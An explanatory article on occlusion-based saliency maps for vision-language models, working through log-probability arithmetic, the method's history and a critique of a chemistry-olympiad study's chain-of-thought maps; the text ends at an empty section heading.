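# Occlusion-based saliency maps for vision-language models

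## Vision-language models, answer probabilities and saliency maps

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text as output. Given a photograph of a street and the question "What colour is the car?", it might answer "red". An occlusion-based saliency map, or occlusion map, is a heatmap showing which parts of the image the answer depends on. To make one, a researcher covers a small region of the image, runs the model again on the same question and records how far the probability of the original answer has fallen, usually on a logarithmic scale. The researcher then repeats this for every other part of the image. The recorded values, drawn as colours over the image, form the map. It can help show whether a model used the graph in an exam question or answered from the wording alone.

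### From pixels to tokens

Suppose a chemistry question shows a titration curve with four points labelled A to D and asks which is the equivalence point, where the added base has exactly used up the acid. The prompt ends by telling the model to reply with only a letter. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested 40 models on 473 questions in roughly this format. The format suits occlusion well because the whole answer is one letter.

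The text of the prompt reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the usual way to put an image into the same form. A vision encoder computes a list of numbers for each small patch of the image, a projector converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as text tokens, and a language model takes the visual tokens and the text together as one sequence.

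Models differ in how much of the image one visual token represents. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that resize each image so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, cut it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and merge each block of four neighbouring patches into one visual token. A titration curve of 1,232 by 616 pixels becomes 3,872 patches and then 968 visual tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, so each token represents a square 56 pixels wide. A square cover of that width, aligned with the grid, hides the area of four tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and one in Gemma 3.

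In most models, a visual token also carries information from outside its own square, because the encoder lets patches exchange information through attention, a mechanism by which each position draws on others with varying weight. In Qwen2.5-VL, most encoder layers limit this exchange to windows of 112 by 112 pixels, but four layers let every patch draw on every other. Tokens for the blank margin may therefore hold some information about the steep part of the curve. Deleting a few visual tokens after the encoder has run would leave that information in the remaining tokens, whereas covering the pixels removes it before it can spread.

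Newer designs give further reason to work on the pixels, because a researcher who covers pixels can ignore differences in how models take in images, at least when making the map. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes a 12-billion-parameter model with no vision encoder, which projects squares of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the language model.

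The language model processes the combined sequence of visual and text tokens layer by layer. At the last position, it produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can write. This list has 151,646 entries in Qwen2.5-VL and about 262,000 in Gemma 4. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass, and the computation needed for an occlusion map is measured in forward passes. The model generates one token per pass, so a long answer takes many passes and a one-letter answer takes one.

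### From logits to log-probability

A token's raw score is called its logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. The softmax function turns a set of logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Suppose the model assigns the logits below to the four letters in the titration question and, for now, that no other token is possible.

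| Option | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.111 | −2.195 |
| B | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.823 | −0.195 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.041 | −3.195 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.025 | −3.695 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. B's logit is 2 higher than A's, which makes B about 7.4 times as probable, and adding 10 to all four logits would not change any of the probabilities.

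The last column is the natural logarithm of the probability. Zero means certainty, and lower values mean less confidence. If all four options were equally likely, each would have a log-probability of −1.386. Each log-probability in the table is the option's logit minus 4.195, the natural logarithm of the third column's total. That total includes all four options, so B's log-probability can change even when its logit does not.

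If we now cover the steep part of the curve and run the model again, B's logit might fall from 4.0 to 3.0 while the others stay the same. B's probability would then be 0.631, and its log-probability would fall from −0.195 to −0.461. The occlusion map records this drop of 0.266 at the covered position. The size of the drop depends on the scale. The plain probability falls by 0.192, and the log-odds (the logarithm of B's probability divided by the probability of everything else) fall by exactly 1.

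The table leaves out about 150,000 other tokens. A real model assigns some probability to these, for example to a line break or to "The" as the start of a sentence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliable language models' answers are, therefore distinguishes a letter's raw probability from its probability after rescaling, which makes the valid letters' probabilities sum to one. If the other tokens take 10 per cent, B's raw probability in the example is 0.741, while its rescaled probability is still 0.823. The distinction matters for a saliency map because covering a region might only make "The" a likelier opening, which would lower the raw value for B but leave the rescaled value unchanged. Cui and colleagues define their scores over A, B, C and D only.

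Even a rescaled letter probability can miss the model's real answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The model may open with a phrase such as "I believe the answer is", which puts the letter several tokens later. Or the first token may be a valid letter but not an answer, like the article "A" in "A titration curve has...". The instruction to reply with only a letter mostly prevents both problems.

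Scoring answers takes more care when a model writes out its reasoning, called chain of thought, before a final answer. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines the practice of ending a prompt with "Let me think step by step." and scoring the answer letters at the next position. This gives the probability that a letter comes straight after the instruction, not the probability that the model chooses that letter after writing out its reasoning. Anyone who makes an occlusion map for a reasoning model has to decide where in the text to take the score.

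### What a saliency map claims

Anyone who publishes a saliency map is claiming that some regions of the input contributed to the model's answer and others did not. This claim can be false even if the answer is right and the map looks sensible.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility in explanations of language systems, and the distinction applies equally to images. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. A map of the titration question that highlights the steep part of the curve, where a chemist would look, is plausible. If the model picked B from the wording of the question, the map is also unfaithful, and the paper argues that this combination may be the worst case. A map can also be faithful but implausible. For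 example, a bright spot on an empty margin may look like a fault in the method but correctly show that the model responds to a stray mark left by the scanner, which is the kind of behavior maps are made to reveal.

Looking at a saliency map is not enough to tell whether it explains the model's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared maps from several saliency methods with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model, and found them strikingly similar. Edges tend to coincide with objects, and people expect a classifier to use objects, so they can easily mistake a picture of edges for an explanation.

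There are three main ways to make a saliency map, and *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) uses much the same division for text. Perturbation methods, such as occlusion, change the input and record how the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how much the answer's score would change in response to a tiny change in each pixel. Attention methods use the attention weights that the model's layers assign to each token.

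Perturbation works on almost any model but takes many forward passes, as *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) points out. This makes it slower than a basic gradient map, which needs only one backward pass (a run through the network from output to input). Attention weights are also quick to compute, but *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) cautions that they do not directly measure a token's causal influence on the output. Occlusion does measure a causal effect, since the researcher changes the image and observes the result, though the change adds a coloured patch as well as removing part of the image.

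### Zeiler and Fergus's grey square

Occlusion maps are older than today's vision-language models. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used them to study an image classifier, an eight-layer network trained on 1.3 million photographs to choose among 1,000 labels. Its final softmax layer gave each label a probability for every photograph. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the network identified an object from the object itself or from its surroundings, since a classifier that had learned to label any scene with water "boat" would be correct on many test photographs.

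They slid a grey square over the photograph and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct label, the most probable label, and the activity of one feature in the network's fifth layer. A feature here is a pattern detector, and they chose the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

The first of the three examples shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The top label remained "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but its probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the top label then became "tennis ball". In the second photograph, of a car, the strongest internal feature responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct label was most sensitive to the wheel. In the third, which contains several objects, the strongest feature responded to human faces, while the output depended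 on the dog. Someone who looked only at the strongest feature would have named the wrong region in the second and third photographs, which is a good reason to measure the output.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was highly sensitive to local structure and did not rely on broad scene context alone. Three photographs are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often it happens across 1,000 labels. The tennis ball result is hard to explain any other way. The paper did not give the size of the occluding square, which affects how fine a map can be.

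In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same facial part in each of five frontal photographs of dogs and measured how consistently this changed the network's internal features from dog to dog. Lower values mean a more consistent change. In the fifth layer, covering the right eye gave 0.067, the left eye 0.069 and the nose 0.079, against 0.107 for random parts of the dog. So the features in that layer depended on what was covered, not only on the presence of a blank patch. By the seventh layer the gap had nearly closed, at about 0.069 for the facial parts and 0.073 for random ones.

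The procedure is not specific to this network. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that perturbation methods examine only the relation between inputs and outputs, so they do not depend on how the model is built. Gradient methods, by contrast, need access to the network's internals.

Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, applied occlusion to a model that answered questions about images. They divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid, covered one cell at a time with a grey patch, and gave the model the altured image with the full question. Each map therefore required 256 forward passes, plus one for the uncovered image. They also applied the method to the text, dropping one word of the question at a time while leaving the image intact.

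Goyal and colleagues tracked the probability of the model's original answer, whereas Zeiler and Fergus had tracked that of the correct label. Tracking the original answer doesn't require knowing the correct one, and it makes it possible to map a wrong answer and see what led to it.

For a current vision-language model, the score is the log-probability of the chosen letter, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The researcher must be able to alter the image and read the score. Cui and colleagues note that the log-probabilities or logits of the options are enough, without access to the model's internals. A commercial service that returns only the written answer is not enough, because if the answer stays "B" under every cover, the researcher cannot tell whether the model's confidence was 0.82 or 0.63.

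## A black square moved across chemistry exam questions

Cui and colleagues give the clearest account of how to make an occlusion map for a current vision-language model, in a chemistry study published in *Communications Chemistry* in December 2025. Most of the study ranks 40 models, and the maps come near the end. Some models had scored much higher when the prompt asked for chain of thought, and the team made the maps to find out whether writing out the reasoning had also changed which parts of the pictures the models relied on.

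### The 473 questions

The questions come from the U.S. National Chemistry Olympiad. According to the American Chemical Society's *About the U.S. National Chemistry Olympiad*, any high school student in the United States can enter the local competitions, and the top performers, more than 1,000 students, go on to take a national exam. The local exam and the first part of the national exam each have 60 multiple-choice questions.

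Cui and colleagues collected 204 multiple-choice questions with images from the local exams of 2000 to 2025 and 269 from the national exams of 1999 to 2025. They transcribed the questions by hand because software for extracting text from the exam PDFs was unreliable, and they took high-resolution screenshots of the figures. Each question has one image and four options. The images are tables, charts, molecular structures, drawings of laboratory apparatus, and a few that fit none of these categories. Local images average 1,234 by 630 pixels and national ones 1,077 by 663. A typical question has 35 to 39 tokens, and its options add another 31.

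GPT-5 had the highest average score, 93.2 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 91.0. The best model with downloadable weights, Intern-S1, scored 58.2 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version of Alibaba's model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), scored 37.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. These scores are from 2025, and OpenAI and Google have released newer models since.

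### Taking away the whole picture

Cui and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the image at all by giving the model only the text. For three OpenAI models, the accuracy with the image (in per cent) and the change without it (in percentage points) were as follows.

| Model | Local, with image | Change without | National, with image | Change without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.4 | −9.3 | 51.6 | −15.6 |
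| GPT-5-nano | 77.9 | −33.3 | 78.2 | −40.9 |
| o4-mini | 87.7 | −35.8 | 87.7 | −41.3 |

Even o4-mini, whose accuracy fell the most, got about 52 per cent of the local questions and 46 per cent of the national ones right with no image, roughly twice what guessing would give. The wording and options of some questions evidently contain enough information for a model to answer them without the image. The exams are also public, so a model may have been trained on some of them. A correct answer to one of these questions therefore doesn't prove that the model used the image.

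One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 2.4 percentage points higher on the local exam without the images. *AI vs. the Olympiad*, a blog post about the study, explains that smaller models often rely on spurious visual cues and get distracted by irrelevant details. That may be true, but the model gained only five questions out of 204, from 63 right to 68. Its score without images, about 33 per cent, is well within the 95 per cent confidence interval for its score with them, which is 24.9 to 37.5 per cent. A safer conclusion is that this model got very little out of the local exam's pictures.

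Removing the image gives one number for a whole exam. That number can't show whether a model that needs the picture relies on the right bond in a molecule or on the letter printed next to it, so the team used occlusion to find out.

### The procedure

The algorithm has five steps.

1. Run the model on the full image and the question, note which option it chooses, and store the log-probability of that option.
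2. Paint a black square, 56 pixels on each side, over one part of the image.
3. Run the model again with the same text and read off the log-probability of the same option, even if the model now prefers another.
4. Subtract the second log-probability from the first.
5. Move the square 28 pixels and repeat from step 2 until it has crossed the whole image.

In simplified notation, the drop that Cui and colleagues calculate at each position is

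$$S(i,j) = \ln p_{\text{full}} - \ln p_{i,j}$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option given the whole image, and $p_{i,j}$ is the probability of the same option with a black square centred at position $(i,j)$. Adding the square multiplies the option's probability by $e^{-S}$. In the titration example, $S$ is 0.266 at the steep part of the curve, so covering that part leaves B with 77 per cent of its former probability. A drop of 0.69 would halve it.

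The sign of $S$ sets the colour. Red marks supportive regions, where the square lowered the model's confidence in its answer, and blue marks suppressive regions, where the square raised it. If the model answered C, the drawing for option B might appear blue, because covering details that favour B can raise the model's confidence in C. The colour scale is symmetric around zero, so equally strong reds and blues represent changes of equal size.

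To keep the published maps readable, the team coloured only the patches with the largest changes in either direction, 15 in the printed example.

They also reduced each map to one number, the occlusion impact, so that they could compare many questions at once.

$$r = \max_{(i,j)} |S(i,j)|$$

A question's impact is the largest change that any single square produced. It ignores the sign, so a question can have a high impact because hiding something made the model more confident. It also depends on one measurement out of several hundred, so a single odd position can set the value for the whole question. Odd results are quite possible because a black square on a mostly white exam diagram is itself a new object, and its presence may shift the answer.

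### What one map costs

On an average local image, the square fits into 43 positions from left to right and 21 from top to bottom.

$$\left(\left\lfloor\frac{1234-56}{28}\right\rfloor+1\right)\times\left(\left\lfloor\frac{630-56}{28}\right\rfloor+1\right) = 43 \times 21 = 903$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down. One more run on the uncovered image brings the total to 904 forward passes. An average national image needs 37 × 22 = 814 passes with the square in place, so one map for each of the 473 questions would take roughly 400,000 passes. A single map would need more than 8,000 passes at the largest dimensions in the dataset, 2,809 by 2,328 pixels.

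For Qwen2.5-VL, an average local image comes to 968 visual tokens, and the question and its options add about 67 more. The model therefore processes over 900,000 tokens to produce a heatmap for one exam question. This is practical with a small model on a researcher's own hardware, but much less attractive through a service that charges by the token.

The overlap between squares accounts for much of the computation. If the square moved 56 pixels at a time, 242 positions would be enough. With the shorter step, almost every point in the image lies under four squares, and any detail up to 28 pixels wide falls completely inside at least one of them, except in a narrow strip along the right and bottom edges. Without overlap, a small charge sign on the border between two squares would never be fully hidden. The 16 by 16 grid that Goyal and colleagues used in 2016 had this weakness, though it needed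 only 257 passes.

A coarser grid needs even less compute. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports that an 8 by 8 occlusion map takes 65 forward passes and proposes a method that needs only 16. It shows the model one band of the image at a time and combines the 16 results into a grid. Unlike occlusion, this tests whether a band is enough for the answer on its own. An 8 by 8 grid is also coarse for chemistry. On an average local image, each cell would be about 154 by 79 pixels, nearly four times the area of the 56-pixel square, and could easily contain a whole functional group.

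These counts assume a one-letter answer. With chain of thought, the model may write 200 tokens before the letter. If it writes fresh reasoning for every position of the square, 903 positions mean about 180,000 generated tokens. The researcher can instead save the reasoning from the uncovered image and feed it back in each time, so that each position again needs only one pass. The two designs measure different things, and the choice between them affects how far readers can trust the study's main conclusion.

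### The square and the visual token

Each square hides 3,136 pixels, about 0.4 per cent of an average local image. How large that is for the model depends on how much of the image one visual token covers.

The settings fit Qwen2.5-VL well because the square covers four of its 28-pixel tokens and moves by one token at each step. The token formulas in *VTCBench* (2025) imply that GLM-4.1V and Kimi-VL also use 28-pixel tokens, but that Qwen3-VL uses 32-pixel tokens. On a 32-pixel grid, the square has the area of about three tokens but completely hides at most one, and at some positions none. A partly black token can still carry the visible part of a bond or label. When used to make maps, the same settings therefore hide different amounts of information from Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL.

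Resizing complicates this further. Cui and colleagues kept the images at their original resolution and left any resizing to each model's own software. If the square is added before Qwen2.5-VL shrinks the image from 1,234 by 630 pixels to 1,232 by 616, the nearest size that fits its grid, the square shrinks too, to a little under 55 pixels in height. Each step down the image also becomes slightly shorter than a token. This mismatch adds up, so by the bottom of the image the square covers one row of tokens completely and about half of the row above and half of the row below.

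Gemma 3 is a more extreme case. Squeezing the average local image into the square format that *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* describes would turn the black square into an upright rectangle of about 41 by 80 pixels, while each token covers 56 by 56 pixels. To match the square to the tokens, a researcher has to calculate the resized dimensions first or paint the square after resizing.

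Another problem is that the square has a fixed size in pixels, while the exam figures vary in size. In a screenshot 2,809 pixels wide and 2,328 high, the square hides about 0.05 per cent of the picture, an eighth of its share in an average one. It might cover a whole substituent in a small drawing of a molecule but only part of one letter in a large one. So a low occlusion impact on a large image may only mean that the square was too small to hide anything useful. The study avoids this problem by comparing two prompts on the same image, but it would affect comparisons between the local and national exams, or between tables and molecules.

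### Higher confidence with chain of thought

For the comparison, the team used one prompt that told the model to answer directly with the option's letter and another that told it to solve the question step by step before giving the letter. The step-by-step prompt made some models much more accurate. GPT-4.1-mini went from 48.3 to 74.6 per cent on the local exam, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 36.8 to 46.1. GPT-5-nano and o4-mini, which already reason before they answer, gained at most 1.1 points.

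The preprint does not identify the model behind the maps and confidence figures. It reports chain-of-thought accuracy for five models: the three in the table above and the two small Qwen models. The 56-pixel square and 28-pixel step suggest one of the Qwen models, because they match its token grid well, but this is a guess.

Cui and colleagues compared only the questions that the model got right under both prompts. This sensibly avoids comparing confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones. But it also excludes every question where chain of thought fixed or introduced an error, and those are arguably the most interesting. They don't say how many questions remained. If the model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, there were at most about 180, because it got only about 75 local and 105 national questions right with the plain prompt. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the limit would be about 145.

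On these questions, the mean log-probability of the chosen option rose from −0.310 with the plain prompt to −0.072 with chain of thought on the local exam, and from −0.345 to −0.076 on the national one. This means a typical probability rose from about 0.73 to 0.93 on the local exam and from about 0.71 to 0.93 on the national one. Chain of thought gave higher confidence than the plain prompt on 80 to 82 per cent of the questions and lower confidence on about 12 per cent. The team counted the rest as ties because the difference was less than 0.001.

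The median gain in log probability was about 0.15, which would raise a probability of 0.80 to 0.93. Gains were more divided on the national questions than on the local ones. About 35 per cent of the national questions hardly changed, while 39 per cent gained 0.41 or more, which multiplies the probability by at least 1.5. Cui and colleagues take this to mean that chain of thought helps most on the hardest questions.

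The rise in confidence is large and consistent, but it may occur because the model's reasoning has already settled on an answer, which the final letter only has to match. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tracked the confidence of 18 models over the course of their reasoning. They found that models tend to reinforce an early choice instead of revising it, which they call answer inertia. If this happened on the chemistry questions, confidence could rise from 0.73 to 0.93 without the model getting any more information from the picture.

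### Smaller peaks, and the claim of broader reliance

Occluding parts of the image had less impact when the model used chain of thought. Cui and colleagues describe the impacts under the plain prompt as large and sharply peaked. They conclude that chain of thought makes the model rely more evenly on several relevant regions, particularly on the national exam, and attribute the better performance to "fundamentally restructuring how visual evidence is processed".

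A lower occlusion impact does not show that the model's reliance has spread, because the impact is only the largest value in the map. Suppose a map has a drop of 0.80 at one position and zero everywhere else. If every value shrinks to an eighth, the impact falls to 0.10, but the model still relies on only one position. Higher confidence alone can cause this kind of shrinkage. Showing that reliance had spread would require a measure such as the share of the total change that comes from the 15 strongest squares, or the number of squares needed to make up half of the total.

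The other support for the claim is an example from stereochemistry, the study of how the atoms of a molecule are arranged in space. The question is about a stereogenic centre, an atom whose attached groups can sit in two mirror-image arrangements. With the plain prompt, the model chose B instead of the correct answer, C, and the map for B shows influence concentrated on one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens). The team then made a second map from the same prompt, tracking the log-probability of C. The coloured area was only slightly wider, and some of it was on option D. With chain of thought, the model chose C, and the map highlights several of the groups around the centre. The second and third maps are the ones to compare because both track C.

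The difference is suggestive, and a chemist would prefer the third map. But the model got this question wrong with the plain prompt, so the averages don't include it. It may not be a real exam question either. The team could not reprint the exam images for copyright reasons, and their data statement calls all the paper's figures "illustrative mock-ups".

Showing a fixed number of patches also affects how spread out a map looks. Fifteen squares cover at most 6 per cent of an average local image, and only about 2.4 per cent if they form a three-by-five block. If one detail dominates, the squares around it all produce large drops and the 15 patches cluster there. If no region has much effect, the top 15 come from many small values that differ by little more than noise, and they are likely to be scattered across the image. A scattered map can therefore mean either that the model is comparing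 evidence from many places or that no single square made much difference to the answer. The size of the drops helps to tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to print the numbers next to the colours.

The blue patches are also easy to misread. A blue patch marks something that still made the model less likely to give its answer. Cui and colleagues say that chain of thought helped the model suppress irrelevant distractors, but a distractor that no longer affected the model would have no colour, because hiding it would change nothing.

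### What happened to the written reasoning?

The preprint's largest omission concerns the chain-of-thought maps. It doesn't specify whether the model wrote new reasoning each time the square moved or the team kept the original reasoning and rescored only the final letter. The published code may not show which, since the team's description of it mentions only evaluation scripts that run on complete images and questions.

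If the reasoning stayed fixed, it might still contain the statement that the group on the left points towards the viewer, even after the square had covered that group. The model could then take its answer from the text. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested how strongly models do this, using pairs of computer-drawn scenes that differed only in which of two overlapping shapes was in front. Zhang let a model write its reasoning about one scene, cut off the concluding sentence, and then asked for the answer with the same reasoning but the other scene. A score of 100 means that the answer follows the image, and 0 means that it ignores the image.

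When the models answered directly, Molmo-7B-D scored 76.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.3. With their own reasoning held fixed, they scored 8.9 and 8.4, and none of the seven models in the main group did better. The result also held for natural photographs, where the average score on left-right questions about mirrored images fell from 69.6 to 3.4. If swapping a whole picture for its opposite barely changes the answer, a black square over 0.4 per cent of the picture is unlikely to change it much. The small occlusion impacts this would produce would mean that the final letter depended less on the image, not that it depended on more of it.

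The two Qwen2.5-VL models that might be behind the chemistry maps were already poor at judging which shape was in front, so their scores had little room to fall in this test. The smaller one scored 3.0 when answering directly and 2.0 with its reasoning fixed, and the larger one scored 8.0 and 3.9. Judging depth in simple drawings also differs from answering chemistry questions, so these scores don't apply directly to the exam questions. Not every model behaves like this. Zhang found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new image when it contradicted their own written description.

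If the model instead wrote new reasoning for every position of the square, covering one important bond could change the whole argument and lead to a different answer. If the probability of C fell from 0.93 to 0.02, its log probability would drop by 3.8, far more than a small loss of confidence would produce. Consistently small impacts would then support the team's interpretation much more strongly, because they would show that the reasoning came out the same whichever small piece of the image was covered.

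Evidence on when models use the image suggests that the first design misses a good deal. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-32B and blocked its attention to the visual tokens from a chosen point in the answer onwards. When the task was to count the objects of a given colour in a simple scene, blocking from the first token of a chain of thought lowered accuracy. Blocking from the 32nd token lowered it about two thirds as much, and blocking from the 64th lowered it very little. When they supplied the colours of all the objects as text, blocking did not lower accuracy at any point they tested. The model needed the image mainly until the necessary facts were in the text.

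A map that scores only the final answer letter, with the reasoning already in place, may therefore miss most of the image's influence. The bond that decided a stereochemistry question could have had its effect 100 tokens earlier, in a sentence that stays the same when the black square covers that bond.

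## What a drop in log-probability measures

Covering either of two squares can produce the same drop in log-probability for different reasons, even when the answer is one letter and the model writes no reasoning first. An option's probability falls when its own logit falls or when another option's logit rises.

### A weaker answer or a stronger rival

In logarithms, the softmax formula for the chosen option $a$ is

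$$\ln p_a = z_a - \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

If $z'$ stands for the logits with the square in place, the drop at that position is

$$S = (z_a - z'_a) + \left(\ln\sum_j e^{z'_j} - \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}\right)$$

The first bracket is the fall in the chosen option's own logit, and the second is the change in the logarithm of the total. In the titration example, covering the steep part of the curve lowered B's logit by 1. This also lowered the logarithm of the total by 0.734, so the drop in log-probability was 0.266. Suppose that covering another square leaves B's logit at 4.0 but raises A's from 2.0 to 3.32, perhaps by hiding a detail that had ruled A out. The drop is again 0.266, so the map shows both squares in the same shade of red.

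| Option | Full image | B's logit falls to 3.0 | A's logit rises to 3.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.111 | 0.232 | 0.319 |
| B | 0.823 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| C | 0.041 | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| D | 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.019 |

A drop in the log-probability of answer B can mean that occlusion weakened B or that it strengthened a competitor such as A. The probabilities of the other options show which happened. If only B weakens, A, C and D all gain in the same proportion. If only A strengthens, C and D fall along with B. One forward pass gives all four values, so a researcher can store them without running the model again and draw separate maps for B against A, B against C and B against D.

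Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, compared maps of a classifier's raw scores with maps of its probabilities. For a photograph of an elephant, the network's three most likely labels were three kinds of elephant. The raw-score maps for these labels looked much alike, because the same features identify every kind. The probability maps looked quite different, and showed that the ears distinguished one kind from the others.

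A log-probability map mostly shows which parts of the image favour one answer option over the others. If a square hides something that supports all four options equally, their logits fall together and the map stays at zero there. The axis labels of a titration curve might be an example, since the model may need them to interpret the figure even though they don't favour B over A. A pale region is therefore only weak evidence that the model did not use that part of the image.

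In the same paper, the VGG network, a 16-layer image classifier, was far more sensitive to a hot-air balloon's basket than to the rest of the picture. Its second choice was "parachute", and Zintgraf and colleagues presume that it had learned to use a square basket to tell the two apart. A basket is useful evidence against that rival class, even though it isn't the most balloon-like part of a balloon.

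### Three scales for the same change

The size of a drop also depends on the scale and on where the probability started. Suppose covering one square lowers an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.90, and covering another square, on a different question, lowers it from 0.50 to 0.41.

| Change | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 2.40 |
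| 0.50 to 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.198 | 0.36 |

The two drops are equal in probability, but the second is twice as large as the first in log-probability, and the first is more than six times as large as the second in log-odds. The choice of scale can therefore change which of two questions shows the larger drop.

The drop in log-probability depends only on the factor by which the answer's probability fell, which is 1.10 in the first case and 1.22 in the second. The drop in log-odds also depends on the factor by which the total probability of all other answers rose. When the answer's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.90, that total rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10, which accounts for 2.30 of the 2.40 drop in log-odds.

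In terms of logits, the log-odds of the chosen option are

$$\ln\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} = z_a - \ln\sum_{j\neq a} e^{z_j}$$

The sum in the log-odds leaves out the chosen option, so if the occluding square changes only that option's logit, the log-odds change by exactly the same amount, whatever the starting probability. A small change of $\delta$ in the logit changes the log-probability by only about $(1-p_a)\,\delta$, so the log-probability moves less when the model is more confident in that option.

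Whether to use probability, log-odds or log-probability depends on the purpose. Probability is useful for measuring how often a sampled answer would change, since a drop of 0.09 means nine fewer of these answers in every hundred. Log-odds are better for comparing how much evidence a region provides across questions with different starting probabilities. Log-probability is used mostly for convenience, because the software returns it directly and the values for successive tokens can be added to score a longer answer.

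Log-odds exaggerate small changes in probability near certainty. If occluding a region lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9999 to 0.999, the log-odds drop by 2.30, while the log-probability drops by only 0.0009. A log-odds map of a very confident answer can therefore show strong colours over regions whose occlusion has no practical effect on what the model writes.

### Prediction difference analysis

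Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko chose log-odds in 2008, before anyone slid grey squares over photographs for a deep network. Their method, prediction difference analysis, compares a classifier's prediction with what it would predict if one feature of the input were unknown. They call the difference the weight of evidence:

$$\text{WE} = \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x) - \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

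Here $c$ is the class, $x$ is the whole input, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. With logarithms to base 2, a value of 1 means that losing the feature halves the odds. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, also base a method of explaining models on weight of evidence, after surveying how people explain things to each other. Weight of evidence is appealing because, under Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale.

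Making a feature unknown is harder. Few classifiers accept an input marked "unknown", and retraining a large network for every patch of every picture is impractical. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko instead replace the feature with many possible values and average the predictions, weighting each value by how common it is.

Zintgraf and colleagues adapted this method to images. They replaced a patch of 10 by 10 pixels at a time, because they expected the loss of a single pixel to make little difference to a network. They drew the replacements from a statistical model that took account of the surrounding pixels within a 14 by 14 square. For each position they drew 10 replacements, ran the network on each, averaged the 10 probabilities, then converted the average to log-odds. Drawing more than 10 made no significant difference. The patches overlapped, and each pixel's final value was the average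 over all the patches that contained it.

This method gives a region a high value only if the region matters to the prediction and the network can't recover it from its surroundings. When the team instead took replacement patches from the same position in other photographs, the maps gave too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, for instance in a picture of a saxophone. Maps from the context-based replacements concentrated more closely on the object.

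The signs of the values need to be interpreted as carefully as those in the chemistry maps. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face supported the label and parts of the body counted against it. The network's second choice was "white wolf", so the white body probably counted as evidence for a wolf. Patch size also affects the maps. The team was surprised that replacing even a single pixel had a measurable effect, but they could not make much sense of the signs at that size. Very large patches gave blurred maps.

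The method keeps the odds finite by moving every probability slightly away from 0 and 1, by an amount that depends on the number of training examples and classes. With 1.3 million photographs and 1,000 labels, as in Zeiler and Fergus's network, this caps the odds at about 1,300 to one. The cap reduces the effect of meaningless changes near certainty, though it would have to be chosen differently for a vision-language model.

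All this takes a lot of computation. On the graphics hardware of the time, one map took an average of 20 minutes with AlexNet, the simplest of the three networks the team tested, and 70 minutes with VGG. Ten replacements for each of the 903 positions on an average local chemistry image would take 9,030 forward passes. Converting a map to log-odds takes no extra passes, and the conversion alone changes how the chemistry results look.

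### The chemistry peaks in log-odds

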